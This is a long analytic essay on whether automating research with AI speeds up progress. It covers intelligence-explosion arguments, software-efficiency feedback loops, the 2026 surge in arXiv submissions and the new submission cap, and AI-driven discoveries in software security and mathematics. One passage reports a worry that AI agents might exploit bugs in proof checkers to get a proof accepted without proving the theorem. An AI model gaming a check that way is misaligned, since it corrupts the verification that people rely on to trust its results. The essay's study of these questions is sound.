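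Yudkowsky also cites the game that Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, won against thousands of people who coordinated online. One game is weak evidence, but it illustrates how poorly people's efforts can combine. If ten thousand mediocre researchers can't do what one excellent researcher can, the number of researchers is a poor guide to what better ones would achieve.

Chollet claims that recursive systems don't sustain exponential growth in practice, and Yudkowsky offers the growth of world GDP as a counterexample. This example shows that a feedback loop can keep going for a long time. But the world's population and stock of machines also grew, so the example can't show how a loop behaves when a main input, such as the number of chips, stays fixed.

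The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agrees with parts of Chollet's second essay but thinks science has accelerated because scientists use its results as tools for further research. For example, quantum physics helped people build computers, which physicists now use for simulations. Chollet had already allowed for such tools in 2012, but he thinks they speed up research just enough to cancel its growing difficulty. Neither measures the two effects, so their disagreement rests on whether science seems to be speeding up.

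Yudkowsky and Chollet disagree most clearly about a thought experiment in which AI researchers' brains run a thousand times faster, but the researchers can do no new physics or biology experiments and have only ordinary computers. Yudkowsky guesses that AI progress might become 50 times as fast. If only their processors became a thousand times faster, he would expect progress to become at most about five times as fast.

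These guesses imply that thinking matters more than twice as much as computing power, since 50 is about 1,000^0.57 and 5 is about 1,000^0.23. Ho and Whitfill's weights, based on OpenAI's research spending, are nearly the reverse, with one third for staff and two thirds for computing power. With those weights, thinking a thousand times faster would make research only about ten times as fast. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017, before companies spent billions of dollars training large language models, so the newer weights are probably more accurate for AI research today.

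### The feedback loop in software

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson rely on recent data about software instead of the history of science. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), they accept that improvements to AI software get harder to find. They illustrate the threshold for r with identical AI systems that each write one paper a month. Progress speeds up if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as many papers as the one before. They assume that these papers all contribute equally, so real paper counts can't simply be substituted for them.

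Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software becomes twice as efficient about every six months, and guess that full automation might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling after automation takes a month, the next ones depend on r:

| r | Length of successive doublings (days) |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 8, 5 |

Progress slows in the upper row, but software still becomes about thirty times as efficient in ten months. Eth and Davidson think this might roughly match the recent yearly growth in AI capacity from software, chips and spending combined. AI could therefore change a great deal within a year even if sceptics are right that the loop fades.

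With the number of chips fixed, their best guess for r is between about 0.5 and 2, so it could fall on either side of the threshold. This range depends partly on judgement. They raise the estimates from efficiency data by up to a factor of two for improvements that multiply one another, and perhaps by another factor of two for new abilities. They then lower the result because researchers would no longer get more chips for experiments. Each adjustment is reasonable, but nobody has measured them well, and together they affect the estimate as much as the data do.

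Eth and Davidson also discuss the ceiling that Chollet left open. Returns must eventually fall to zero, because there is a limit to what any set of chips can do, but they see no reason for that limit to lie just above human ability. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that, on some measures, language models need roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does. If human efficiency were the ceiling, the efficiency of AI software in Chollet's model could double more than fifteen times before progress reached its fastest rate. The comparison with people is very uncertain, because it requires an estimate of how much computation a brain does.

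The time it takes to train new systems is another possible obstacle. Eth and Davidson reply that companies can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, if training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company could train a system that would once have needed ten times as much computing power as the last one, and do it in a third of the time. About a third of the progress, counted in doublings, would then go into speed instead of ability. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it.

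*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, is more sceptical about the same loop. It predicts that AI models will become central to their own development, but that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. It expects more of the work to be lost or repeated as companies add agents and computing power. In the idea production function, this would mean a low λ, the exponent for how well researchers work in parallel. λ could also fall as the number of agents grows into the millions, far more than the number of people in any research team in the historical data.

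### Twenty-five-fold growth against 4%

The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse argue that research could speed up enormously even without a software feedback loop, which they think is about as likely as not. They note that the computing power available for running AI systems grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of running a system of a given ability falls about tenfold. The number of equally capable AI researchers that companies can run therefore grows about 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% a year for human research effort.

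The tenfold figure is based partly on prices. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, cost $20 per million tokens (the pieces of words that language models process) when it came out in late 2022. By early 2025, a better model cost about $0.04. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or profit margins shrink, so MacAskill and Moorhouse may have counted some of the growth in hardware twice.

They describe AI effort as growing about 600 times faster than human effort, based on annual growth rates of 2,400% and 4%. The gap is only about 80 times when measured by how often each doubles, since AI effort doubles 4.6 times a year and human effort doubles once every eighteen years.

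Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would start to grow at nearly the AI rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that achieving a century of technological progress in a decade would take a 600-fold increase in effort, allowing for new ideas getting harder to find and for researchers duplicating each other's work. A rough estimate gives a similar figure. Human effort growing at 4% a year increases about fiftyfold over a century, and fitting ten years of progress into each year takes at least ten times as much again, for a total of at least 500-fold. Even in their conservative scenario, AI effort grows ten-million-fold over the decade. On these figures, diminishing returns are far too weak to prevent a large acceleration.

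This argument is weakest on experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for them by multiplying the required effort by about ten, which is a guess. They argue that fields such as mathematics and computer science could advance with few physical experiments, and that abundant AI labour would make the remaining experiments much better. But if labour had a weight of only one third, as in Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, and laboratories didn't expand, AI labour would have to grow by a factor of 600³, or about 200 million. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario would fall short of that, but their aggressive one, with hundred-trillion-fold growth, would not.

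James Fodor, a cognitive science researcher, objected that MacAskill and Moorhouse count better hardware and software as growth in AI research effort but measure human research effort only by the number of researchers, even though human researchers also get better tools every year.

He is right about the asymmetry, but it doesn't change the result much. The 25-fold figure counts AI researchers of constant ability, so it is fairly similar to a headcount. Even if better tools made each human researcher 40% more productive every year, which would be remarkable, human effort would grow by 46% a year, and AI effort would still double more than eight times as often.

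Fodor's doubts about extrapolation are more serious. He pointed out that the trends depend on one another, because companies would probably invest less in computing power if algorithms stopped improving. Many technologies also improve quickly at first and then slow down, as genome sequencing did.

In his answer, Moorhouse didn't address the point about tools. He agreed that nobody can simply assume the trends will continue, but noted that they had already held over many orders of magnitude. He put the chance of a software-only intelligence explosion at perhaps 40%. He also accepted a version of Thorstad's bottleneck argument: if AI makes a fifth of a researcher's work a thousand times faster, the researcher speeds up by at most 25%.

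### What would count as evidence

Chollet treats the history of science as evidence of what happens when a system improves itself, while Yudkowsky thinks it mostly shows what happens when a society hires more scientists. AI research would differ from that history if each improvement supplied more research effort without requiring more trained people or chips. An AI company could test this by automating its research, holding its staff and chips constant, and timing successive doublings of software efficiency. If three or four doublings in a row each took less time than the one before, there would be strong evidence for an explosion. If each took longer than the one before, the sceptics would be right about this feedback loop. A single sudden speed-up would be weak evidence, because it could be what Thorstad calls accelerated growth, a jump that then fades.

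Companies are unlikely to stop buying chips for such a test, so someone would have to estimate how much of the progress came from more hardware. Eth and Davidson want companies to measure their software progress continuously and report it to trusted outsiders, partly as an early warning.

Fodor and Moorhouse also disagree about whether existing estimates of returns apply to AI research as a whole. The estimates come from narrow fields such as computer vision and logic solvers, and Fodor doubts that they apply to systems with abilities as broad as a researcher's. Moorhouse suggests that narrow fields might run out of ideas sooner, since there are only so many ways to improve a program that plays checkers. Companies could measure the returns to AI research by recording how much research each doubling of efficiency took, as Stockfish's developers in effect do when they log their tests. If AI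 labour grows in proportion to efficiency and works well in parallel, the sceptics are right only if each doubling takes more than twice as much research as the last.

The role of experiments may be the easiest to test. A company could make one team's AI researchers ten times as fast and leave the team's computing power for experiments unchanged. If experiments alone limited progress, the team would progress no faster. The weights from OpenAI's spending imply that it would progress about twice as fast, and Yudkowsky's guesses imply nearly four times as fast. If Chollet is right that brains were never a significant bottleneck, its pace would barely change.

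## What paper counts show once AI writes papers

For most of the past century, the number of papers was a reasonable guide to the number of people doing research, because output per person hardly changed. But writing a paper took a lot of work then. 闻乐 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese technology site QbitAI, describes how the researcher Raphael Wimmer spent 54 seconds using an AI tool to write up an experiment he had never done.

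### How much more AI users publish

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much more researchers publish once they write with AI. The study uses 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). It excludes the core fields of AI research, where a boom in the subject itself could be mistaken for an effect of the tools.

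To detect AI help, the study compared the words in abstracts from before 2023 with those in GPT-3.5's rewrites of them. The model favours certain words, so an abstract with many of them probably had AI help. The study counted authors as "adopters" from their first paper that crossed a set threshold onward.

Kusumegi and colleagues then compared adopters with similar authors who showed no sign of AI use. Suppose adopters go from 4 papers a year to 6, while the others go from 4 to 4.4. Adopters' output has risen by 50%, but a 10% rise would probably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect is 1.5 / 1.1, an increase of 36%. That is also the size of the effect they found on arXiv:

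| | All adopters | Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries | Asian names, institutions in Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 36.2% | 23.7% | 37.7% |
| bioRxiv | 52.9% | 40.0% | 89.3% |
| SSRN | 59.8% | 46.2% | 88.9% |

(For the last group on arXiv, the paper also gives a figure of 43.0%.)

On bioRxiv and SSRN, researchers at Asian institutions increased their paper output far more than those in English-speaking countries, probably because more of them write in a second language. This suggests that much of the increase comes from easier writing, which can add papers without adding research. But researchers may also spend the time they save on more experiments, and the study can't separate the two effects.

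The study also doesn't show that AI caused the increase, as Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge. Someone with several projects close to completion has good reason to try a writing tool and would have published more anyway. Authors who publish more are also more likely to be flagged by mistake. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of human-written abstracts, an author with two papers would have a 10% chance of being wrongly counted as an "adopter", and an author with ten papers a 40% chance. Comparing similar authors reduces this problem but may not remove it. Other errors make the estimate too low, since people who heavily edit the AI's text escape detection and end up in the comparison group.

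Still, the size of the effect is plausible. Li and colleagues found a 41% rise among people who published on arXiv in both 2021 and 2025, though they didn't separate AI users from everyone else.

### Complex prose and weaker papers

Kusumegi and colleagues also looked at the quality of the papers. They scored the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length, and checked which preprints from 2023 onwards had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers with no detected AI help, but with a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

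The reversal comes from comparing AI-assisted papers with one another, so it doesn't mean that they are worse on average than other papers. Complexity may simply reflect how much of the text the AI wrote. Reviewers may also have recognised the style and marked it down, in which case the scores partly measure their dislike of AI prose. Preprints had at most eighteen months to get published, which is short in many fields.

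Even so, the result matters for anyone who counts papers. Merton's argument that each published paper is a contribution the community has accepted depends on editors and referees screening out bad papers. Good writing used to help them do this quickly. If it no longer does, they have to read more closely just as more papers arrive.

### The surge at arXiv

arXiv's growth didn't speed up straight after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The table combines the totals that Boboris gives for each September with the November 2022 figure from Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*.

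| Month | Submissions | Growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | – |
| November 2022 | 17,271 | 9.5% |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 10% |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 40% |

An effect like the one Kusumegi and colleagues measured could easily have gone unnoticed in the totals up to 2024. If a fifth of authors had adopted AI and each published 36% more, the total would have risen by only 7%.

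That effect is too small to explain the later surge. At the old pace, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026. If every author had then published 36% more, the total would have been about 33,700, still well short of the 40,363 it received. More people must have been submitting, or newer tools must have raised output further. Kusumegi and colleagues expected newer tools to raise output, since their data end before AI models that reason at length arrived.

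Submissions grew most in arXiv's artificial intelligence category, increasing more than sixfold in two years. They roughly doubled in the other categories, so the popularity of AI research can't fully explain the surge.

### Two papers a month

Since 1 October 2026, each person may submit at most two papers to arXiv per calendar month, across all subjects. According to 闻乐, rejected papers count towards the limit, but a co-authored paper counts only against the person who submits it. Five colleagues who take turns can therefore submit ten joint papers a month. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out how many papers an author with AI tools can reasonably submit.

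arXiv relies on about 300 volunteer moderators, so September's papers came to roughly 135 for each of them. In a statement that Gault quotes, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time. Other people's papers can wait days or weeks as a result. Cutts is sympathetic to the limit because publication isn't the same as progress, so slowing one needn't slow the other.

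Avasthi (2026), in a blog post drafted with the AI model Claude, objects that moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record. She argues that if a small share of authors cause the trouble, arXiv should deal with them directly. Under the current limit, a laboratory that has finished three papers after two years of work has to hold one back, while a paper mill (a business that sells authorship of papers) can rotate its submitters. She would rather have software check each paper against its data and code. The blogger telescoper (2026) also expects large collaborations to get round the limit by having different co-authors submit.

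Avasthi is right about the loophole, but the limit is more selective than she suggests. Most researchers write only a few papers a year, so the limit mainly affects people who submit many, roughly the group Dietterich complains about.

Submissions didn't fall in the first month of the limit. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4% more than in September. With a limit of two papers each, at least 21,076 people must have submitted, so most of the volume must come from many people submitting once or twice, or from colleagues taking turns. One month is too short to judge the policy, because October has also set records in earlier years and the total might have been higher without the limit.

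### A count that depends on moderators

Dietterich can be right about the heavy submitters even though the total kept rising, because the total may exclude many of their papers. *Monthly Submissions* (2026), arXiv's statistics page, lists 2,980,812 submissions up to 12 March 2026. That figure plus the 2,431 articles that arXiv took over from elsewhere equals the number of articles available to read, so "submissions" evidently means papers that passed moderation.

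The number of papers an archive posts depends on how strict its moderators are as well as on how much people write. According to engrXiv's *wrap of 2025* (2025), the engineering archive's moderators declined roughly half of all submissions that year, after coherent but poor AI-written papers began arriving in large numbers. If an archive receives twice as many papers but accepts 45% of them instead of 90%, it posts the same number as before.

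arXiv had already tightened its rules several times before October. In late 2025 it stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had passed peer review. In January 2026 it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established one. Since May, authors have risked a year's suspension if a paper contains what its scientific director, quoted by CERN Courier (2026), calls "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as references to papers that don't exist. All these rules hold the count down, so the number of papers that people tried to post has probably grown even faster than the official total.

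### Could more papers mean less progress?

Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "production-progress paradox" to mean that publication is growing exponentially while progress is constant or slowing. They think AI will probably make it worse. They compare AI companies and funders to people adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth.

Chu and Evans argue that new ideas are easier to miss when there are more papers. Universities reward people for the number of papers they publish, and AI makes that number easier to raise.

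They also expect more errors. Even before generative AI, mistakes in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. Of more than 400 papers that used AI to diagnose COVID-19, none produced a clinically useful tool. They worry too that AI models could prolong the use of wrong theories by making them predict well. With enough data, a model built on Ptolemy's circles might have predicted the planets' positions so accurately that astronomers felt little need for Kepler's theory.

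Whether more papers slow science down depends on how many of the papers AI adds are valuable and how well readers can filter them. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, 50 of them valuable, and its researchers have time to read 200 at random. They will find about 10 of the valuable ones. If AI adds 1,000 worthless papers, they will find only about 5. If one in twenty of the added papers is valuable, they will still find about 10, and a filter that removes half the worthless papers would raise that to about 19.

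Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the paradox. They say progress has been constant or slowing by every available measure, but the costs of DNA sequencing and solar modules fell exponentially for decades. A wider gap between papers and progress also needn't mean slower progress. If AI doubles the number of papers and speeds up discovery by 20%, the gap grows, but science is still better off.

The more serious objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a tool for human scientists, much like the models of mid-2025. An AI system that does research itself can read every paper in its field, so human attention limits it much less. Where software can check the results, as with formal proofs in mathematics, checking needn't fall behind even if the number of papers grows quickly. This objection is persuasive for mathematics and parts of computer science, but much less so for medicine, where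 somebody still has to run the trial. Narayanan and Kapoor don't regard a slowdown as inevitable, and they want developers to build AI tools for catching errors rather than for producing more papers.

### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

So far, AI tools seem to lead readers to less famous papers, easing the problem that Chu and Evans found in large fields. They would worsen it if they kept recommending the same famous papers. In February 2023, Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Kusumegi and colleagues used records of 246 million views and downloads to compare people who reached arXiv through Bing with those who came through Google. Relative to Google users, Bing users began to open books 26% more often, and the papers they opened were slightly newer and less cited.

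After adopting AI, authors also cited books about 12% more often, and the works they cited were four to five months newer and had 2% fewer citations. These shifts are small, and an author can cite a paper that a chatbot suggested without reading it. The Bing data are more convincing because they record what people opened.

Scientists can cite a wider range of work while studying a narrower range of topics. Suppose ten biologists work on ten different diseases and each cites only specialists in their own. If AI tools lead all ten to the one disease with the most data, they may cite a much wider literature while the field studies fewer diseases. *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus*, the title of a 2024 study by Hao, Xu, Li and Evans that Kusumegi and colleagues cite, describes a result of this sort. The findings about citations and topics could both be true, and the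 one about topics matters more for whether knowledge keeps growing.

### Which counts still work

Paper counts from before about 2023 are still a decent measure of research activity. Studies of whole archives can probably use slightly later counts, since arXiv's total followed its earlier trend until at least September 2024. Comparisons between individual authors need the earlier cut-off, because some authors were already publishing far more with AI help.

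Comparing the paper counts of groups within one archive or conference at one time also still makes sense, since the groups face the same rules and moderators. Comparing growth in their output is riskier. Suppose a group in English-speaking countries and a group in Asia each post 100 preprints a year on bioRxiv. If everyone in both groups adopted AI and gained as much as adopters from their region did in the study, the first group would post about 140 and the second about 189, even if neither had hired anyone.

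Recent paper counts can't show how much research people are doing or whether science has sped up. Forecasters who use them to measure research effort will also tend to underestimate r. The number of papers on someone's CV has become a poor measure of their work too, and removing bad papers won't fix that. In *No. 028*, Torres (2026) reports a warning by the mathematician Eric Dolores-Cuenca about paper mills whose AI systems solve important problems and whose customers publish the correct proofs as their own. Such papers would add to knowledge, but readers couldn't tell from them how much work the named authors had done.

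Archives could make their totals more informative by also publishing how many papers their moderators rejected and how many different people submitted. Recent counts can still be useful when compared with a record of results, such as combinatorics submissions with the combinatorics problems that mathematicians and AI systems have solved.

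## Whether discoveries themselves have sped up

An alternative to counting papers is to choose a list of unsolved problems, or a measure of performance such as the strength of a chess program, and track how quickly the problems are solved or the performance improves. Unlike paper counts, these results don't rise when researchers split one study into four papers. By this test, mathematics sped up enormously in the second half of 2026, while public records of better algorithms had hardly changed by August.

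### Lists of open problems

The best lists of open problems define in advance what counts as a solution. Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026) describe a collection of 1,029 open conjectures written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, so nobody can argue later about what the problem was. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* project asks contributors of open problems to rate how notable a solution would be, how many mathematicians have seriously tried to find one, and how long the best-placed mathematician would need for an even chance of success.

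The value of counting solved problems depends on which problems are on the list. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) points out that anyone can produce open problems, for instance by asking for a very distant digit of pi, but that solving most of them would teach nobody anything. Lists also omit questions that nobody has thought to ask. A 1900 list of open problems in geology, for example, would not have included whether continents move.

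Records of discoveries can also misdate them. A website devoted to the conjectures of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, listed 1,179 of them, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* The site changed 111 of these from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier.

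Lists work best where people can easily check a solution, so they suit mathematics and software better than medicine. A public record also can't include discoveries that companies keep secret.

### Three fields up to August 2026

METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, published the broadest attempt at such a count, *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (Cunningham and Rush, 2026). Cunningham and Rush looked for changes of pace around January 2026 in software security, mathematics and algorithms. AI agents collected the data, and the two expect that some mistakes remain. They concluded that discoveries of security flaws had accelerated sharply, mathematical results somewhat, and improvements to algorithms not dramatically.

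The security figures are the clearest. cURL is a program that transfers data over the internet, and OpenSSL is one that encrypts it. The last column of the table converts the 2026 figures to a full year.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
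| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

AI systems found at least 18 of the 39 flaws in OpenSSL. At Microsoft, only 1.3% of the records credit AI, so AI's role in the increase there is less certain. The flaws AI finds also seem more likely to be minor. In cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI are rated low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21.

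The number of flaws that attackers use was 10% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number of known flaws rose 45%. Attackers often take months to exploit a flaw, so the gap may narrow.

Saxe (2026), in *Solutions to the vulnpocalypse are here. They’re just not evenly distributed*, gives newer figures for dangerous flaws that let a stranger break into a company's internet-facing systems without logging in or getting anyone to click anything. About 126 of these were disclosed per quarter in 2025, and 617 between July and September 2026. The increase therefore isn't confined to trivial bugs, but Saxe thinks such charts mostly show that defenders are finding more flaws. A security flaw is also a very local discovery, because it concerns one program and stops mattering once everyone has installed the fix.

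In mathematics, papers and discoveries could be compared over the same months. Monthly arXiv submissions in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, averaged 368 in 2025, then rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. The lists of open problems changed much less. Across five well-known lists, AI had helped solve three entries, one of them only in part.

Ben Green's list of 100 problems, mostly in number theory and combinatorics, shows how weak this evidence was. Mathematicians solved 13 of them between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. Three more were solved in the first seven and a half months of 2026, counting one half-solved problem. At the old rate, we would expect about one in that time, and there would be three or more by chance about one time in nine.

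Some of the extra papers may reflect anxiety. Auffinger (2026), in *Open problems, open mathematics*, reports that trainees were rushing papers online for fear that someone else would quickly carry out strategies described in earlier work. Other colleagues told him they would stop posting on arXiv. Both reactions change the number of papers posted without changing how much mathematics anyone has discovered.

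### Why algorithms hadn't sped up

Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in any of seven data series on algorithms. Two track public contests to train a small AI system as fast as possible, nanoGPT for a language model and CIFAR-10 for an image classifier. The others cover the chess program Stockfish, file compression, two measures of progress on a type of planning problem, and the theoretical speed of multiplying matrices.

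The chess program Stockfish gained about 50 Elo points a year between 2013 and 2026, with no sign that the rate changed. Its developers credited a language model in only one accepted change, which made the program 0.6% faster. In the CIFAR-10 contest, an AI system cut the record training time of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, but people had made improvements of that size before.

Some of the seven could hardly have shown an acceleration by August. Gurobi, a company that sells planning software, publishes one speed comparison a year and hadn't yet published 2026's. Nobody had set a new record in the compression contest since October 2023, and its rules forbid the graphics chips that AI models normally run on. The bound for matrix multiplication had barely moved since 2010. Any conclusion is therefore based mostly on nanoGPT, CIFAR-10 and Stockfish. They still matter because they measure software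 efficiency, the output that forecasts of automated research depend on.

Cunningham and Rush offer four possible reasons why some fields sped up and others didn't: people may have spent more on AI in some fields, or those fields may suit AI better, while in others companies may keep more discoveries secret or the data may be worse. Easy checking can't be the whole explanation, because a computer can test a change to the chess engine Stockfish as automatically as it can test a break-in.

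Spending probably explains part of the difference. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing security flaws, and nobody has spent anything like that on a chess program. Secrecy should matter most for algorithms, because a company usually has to disclose a flaw to get it fixed but has a strong incentive to keep a better training method to itself. Anthropic also limits how much its public models help with building frontier AI, which could slow progress in contests like nanoGPT. Someone could test the spending explanation by spending as much on these contests as companies spend on security.

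### From one result to 372

The August assessment of mathematics was soon out of date. On 20 May, OpenAI had announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls it the first historically significant proof by an AI model. In June, mathematicians graded AI answers to ten research problems in the First Proof test. Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* reports that seven got a passing grade, across four AI systems. OpenAI announced ten more advances on 1 August and published results on 372 open problems at once on 6 October.

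The sequence 1, 10, 372 is better evidence of how much had changed by October than of the pace of growth from month to month, because companies choose when to publish and how many results to save up first.

According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026), the October release fully solved 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) and solved special cases of another 27%. For 42% there was a complete proof in Lean. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal at the frontier of mathematics.

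OpenAI also gave the number of attempts, which is unusual for such announcements. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that the model tried about 4,000 problems. This means it made some progress on 9% of them and fully solved about 6%.

The results took very little human effort, as most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing power for the average result at roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs between $100 and $1,000. An OpenAI statement about the ten August results, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, gives a cost within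 that range, at about $2,000 for all ten, or about $200 each.

These costs cover only the successful attempts. Each fully solved problem took about 17 attempts, so if a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, each solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000. That is still far less than a mathematician's annual salary, and mathematicians had failed for decades to solve many of these problems. The estimate leaves out the cost of training the model, which OpenAI would have paid anyway, and the time people spent choosing problems and preparing papers.

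One of the October results also shows that a major discovery can leave a performance measure almost unchanged. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes new methods for multiplying large whole numbers and for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing. They broke a barrier that had stood since the 1960s, a running time proportional to n · log n, by lowering the exponent on the logarithm from 1 to about 0.9999999999999. Even for an input of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, far more than any computer could store, that would save less than a trillionth of the work, so a breakthrough on a list of open problems would not show up in a record of computing speeds.

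### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, is that the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. It gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that Alpöge published the proof as computer code with a four-page note, but no paper.

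The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, so no person could have refereed it in the usual way, but volunteers checked it within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) lists four requirements, all of which the proof met: the hypothesis is stated correctly, the code runs without errors, the final theorem is that same statement, and independent proof checkers accept every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also found no errors when he checked all 175,187 files on his university's servers.

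A count of machine-checked proofs is only as reliable as the checkers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. He had not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to, but he still wrote a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness and had it ready in time for the Riemann proof.

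The Riemann hypothesis also illustrates a problem with adding up results. One of the most celebrated results in OpenAI's October release was that the zeta function and a family of related functions have no zeros in part of the region where mathematicians couldn't previously rule them out. Six weeks later, that result had become a special case of Alpöge's proof, which rules out zeros in the rest of the region too, for the same functions. Both are real discoveries, but counting them as two overstates what mathematicians now know.

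### Thirty-two of the hundred most-discussed problems

The best attempt to put these events on one scale is Damon Binder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). Binder wanted to separate problems like the Riemann hypothesis from obscure ones. He mentions ten Erdős problems whose solution OpenAI announced in October 2025. These problems were so little known that hardly anyone had noticed the solutions already in the literature.

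He ranked open problems by how often papers in zbMATH Open, the main index of mathematical literature, mention them in their titles and abstracts. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a full year was four, in 1984 and 2008.

| Rank | Solved 1975–2025 | Share solved per year | Solved since May 2026 | Share solved per year | Speed-up |
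|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 1.0% | 5 | 95% | 96 times |
| 11–30 | 10 | 1.0% | 4 | 38% | 39 times |
| 31–100 | 39 | 1.1% | 23 | 62% | 57 times |
| 101–300 | 123 | 1.3% | 63 | 60% | 47 times |

The number of times a problem is mentioned partly reflects how many people work on related problems, and a problem that splits into many special cases will generate many papers, so frequent mentions don't prove that a problem is important. Binder also chose his ranking rule after most of the solutions had appeared, so the list wasn't strictly fixed in advance. But a mechanical rule leaves little room to hand-pick problems, and the speed-up is similar throughout the list.

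Another ranking supports the same conclusion. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) uses language models to compare problems in pairs and judge which matters more. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI's October release alone included proofs for 90 of those 500. ProofAtlas warns that its ranking isn't an expert consensus, but two such different lists are unlikely to both be full of problems that happen to be easy for AI.

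Even if half of the 32 solutions turned out to be wrong, the remaining 16 would still be four times the old record for a full year, and would have taken half as long.

AI doesn't seem to be solving just one kind of problem, either. Mathematicians had speculated that language models were mainly good at finding counterexamples. In Binder's top 300, explicit counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the problems people solved over the previous decade.

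### What the human record looked like before

Binder's figures also cover the period before AI. People solved 54 of the top 100 problems between 1975 and 2025. At most 31 of those solutions came after 1991, so at least 23 came in the first seventeen years. That is an average of at least 1.35 a year through 1991 and at most 0.91 a year afterwards. With numbers this small, the decline could be chance. But if the number of solutions per year had doubled every seventeen years, roughly as the scientific literature has over the long run, we would expect only about eight of the 54 in the first seventeen years.

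So the rate at which mathematicians solved famous problems didn't grow with the literature. This fits the linear view better than the exponential one, and it is firmer evidence than the waiting times of 61 conjectures. But it isn't decisive, because a list that always has 100 places can't show exponential growth for long. The number of less famous problems solved may well have grown much faster.

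### Much less human effort per solution

Mathematicians' output per unit of human effort rose steeply in 2026, when the number of famous problems solved per year rose about fiftyfold without a jump in the number of mathematicians. Binder estimates that a paper takes about 0.37 years of full-time research, and he uses that as a rough lower bound for the human effort behind a solution. For the nine AI solutions where he had enough data, the computing power cost $110 on average. Writing a proof in Lean cost $940 on average, over a larger set of problems, so checking a solution now seems to cost more than finding it.

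Some problems cost far more to solve. Binder puts the cost of solving the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, at $2.7 million. The labs publish little about their computing, and he calls all these estimates highly uncertain. But they would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds for the typical solution to cost as much as a human one.

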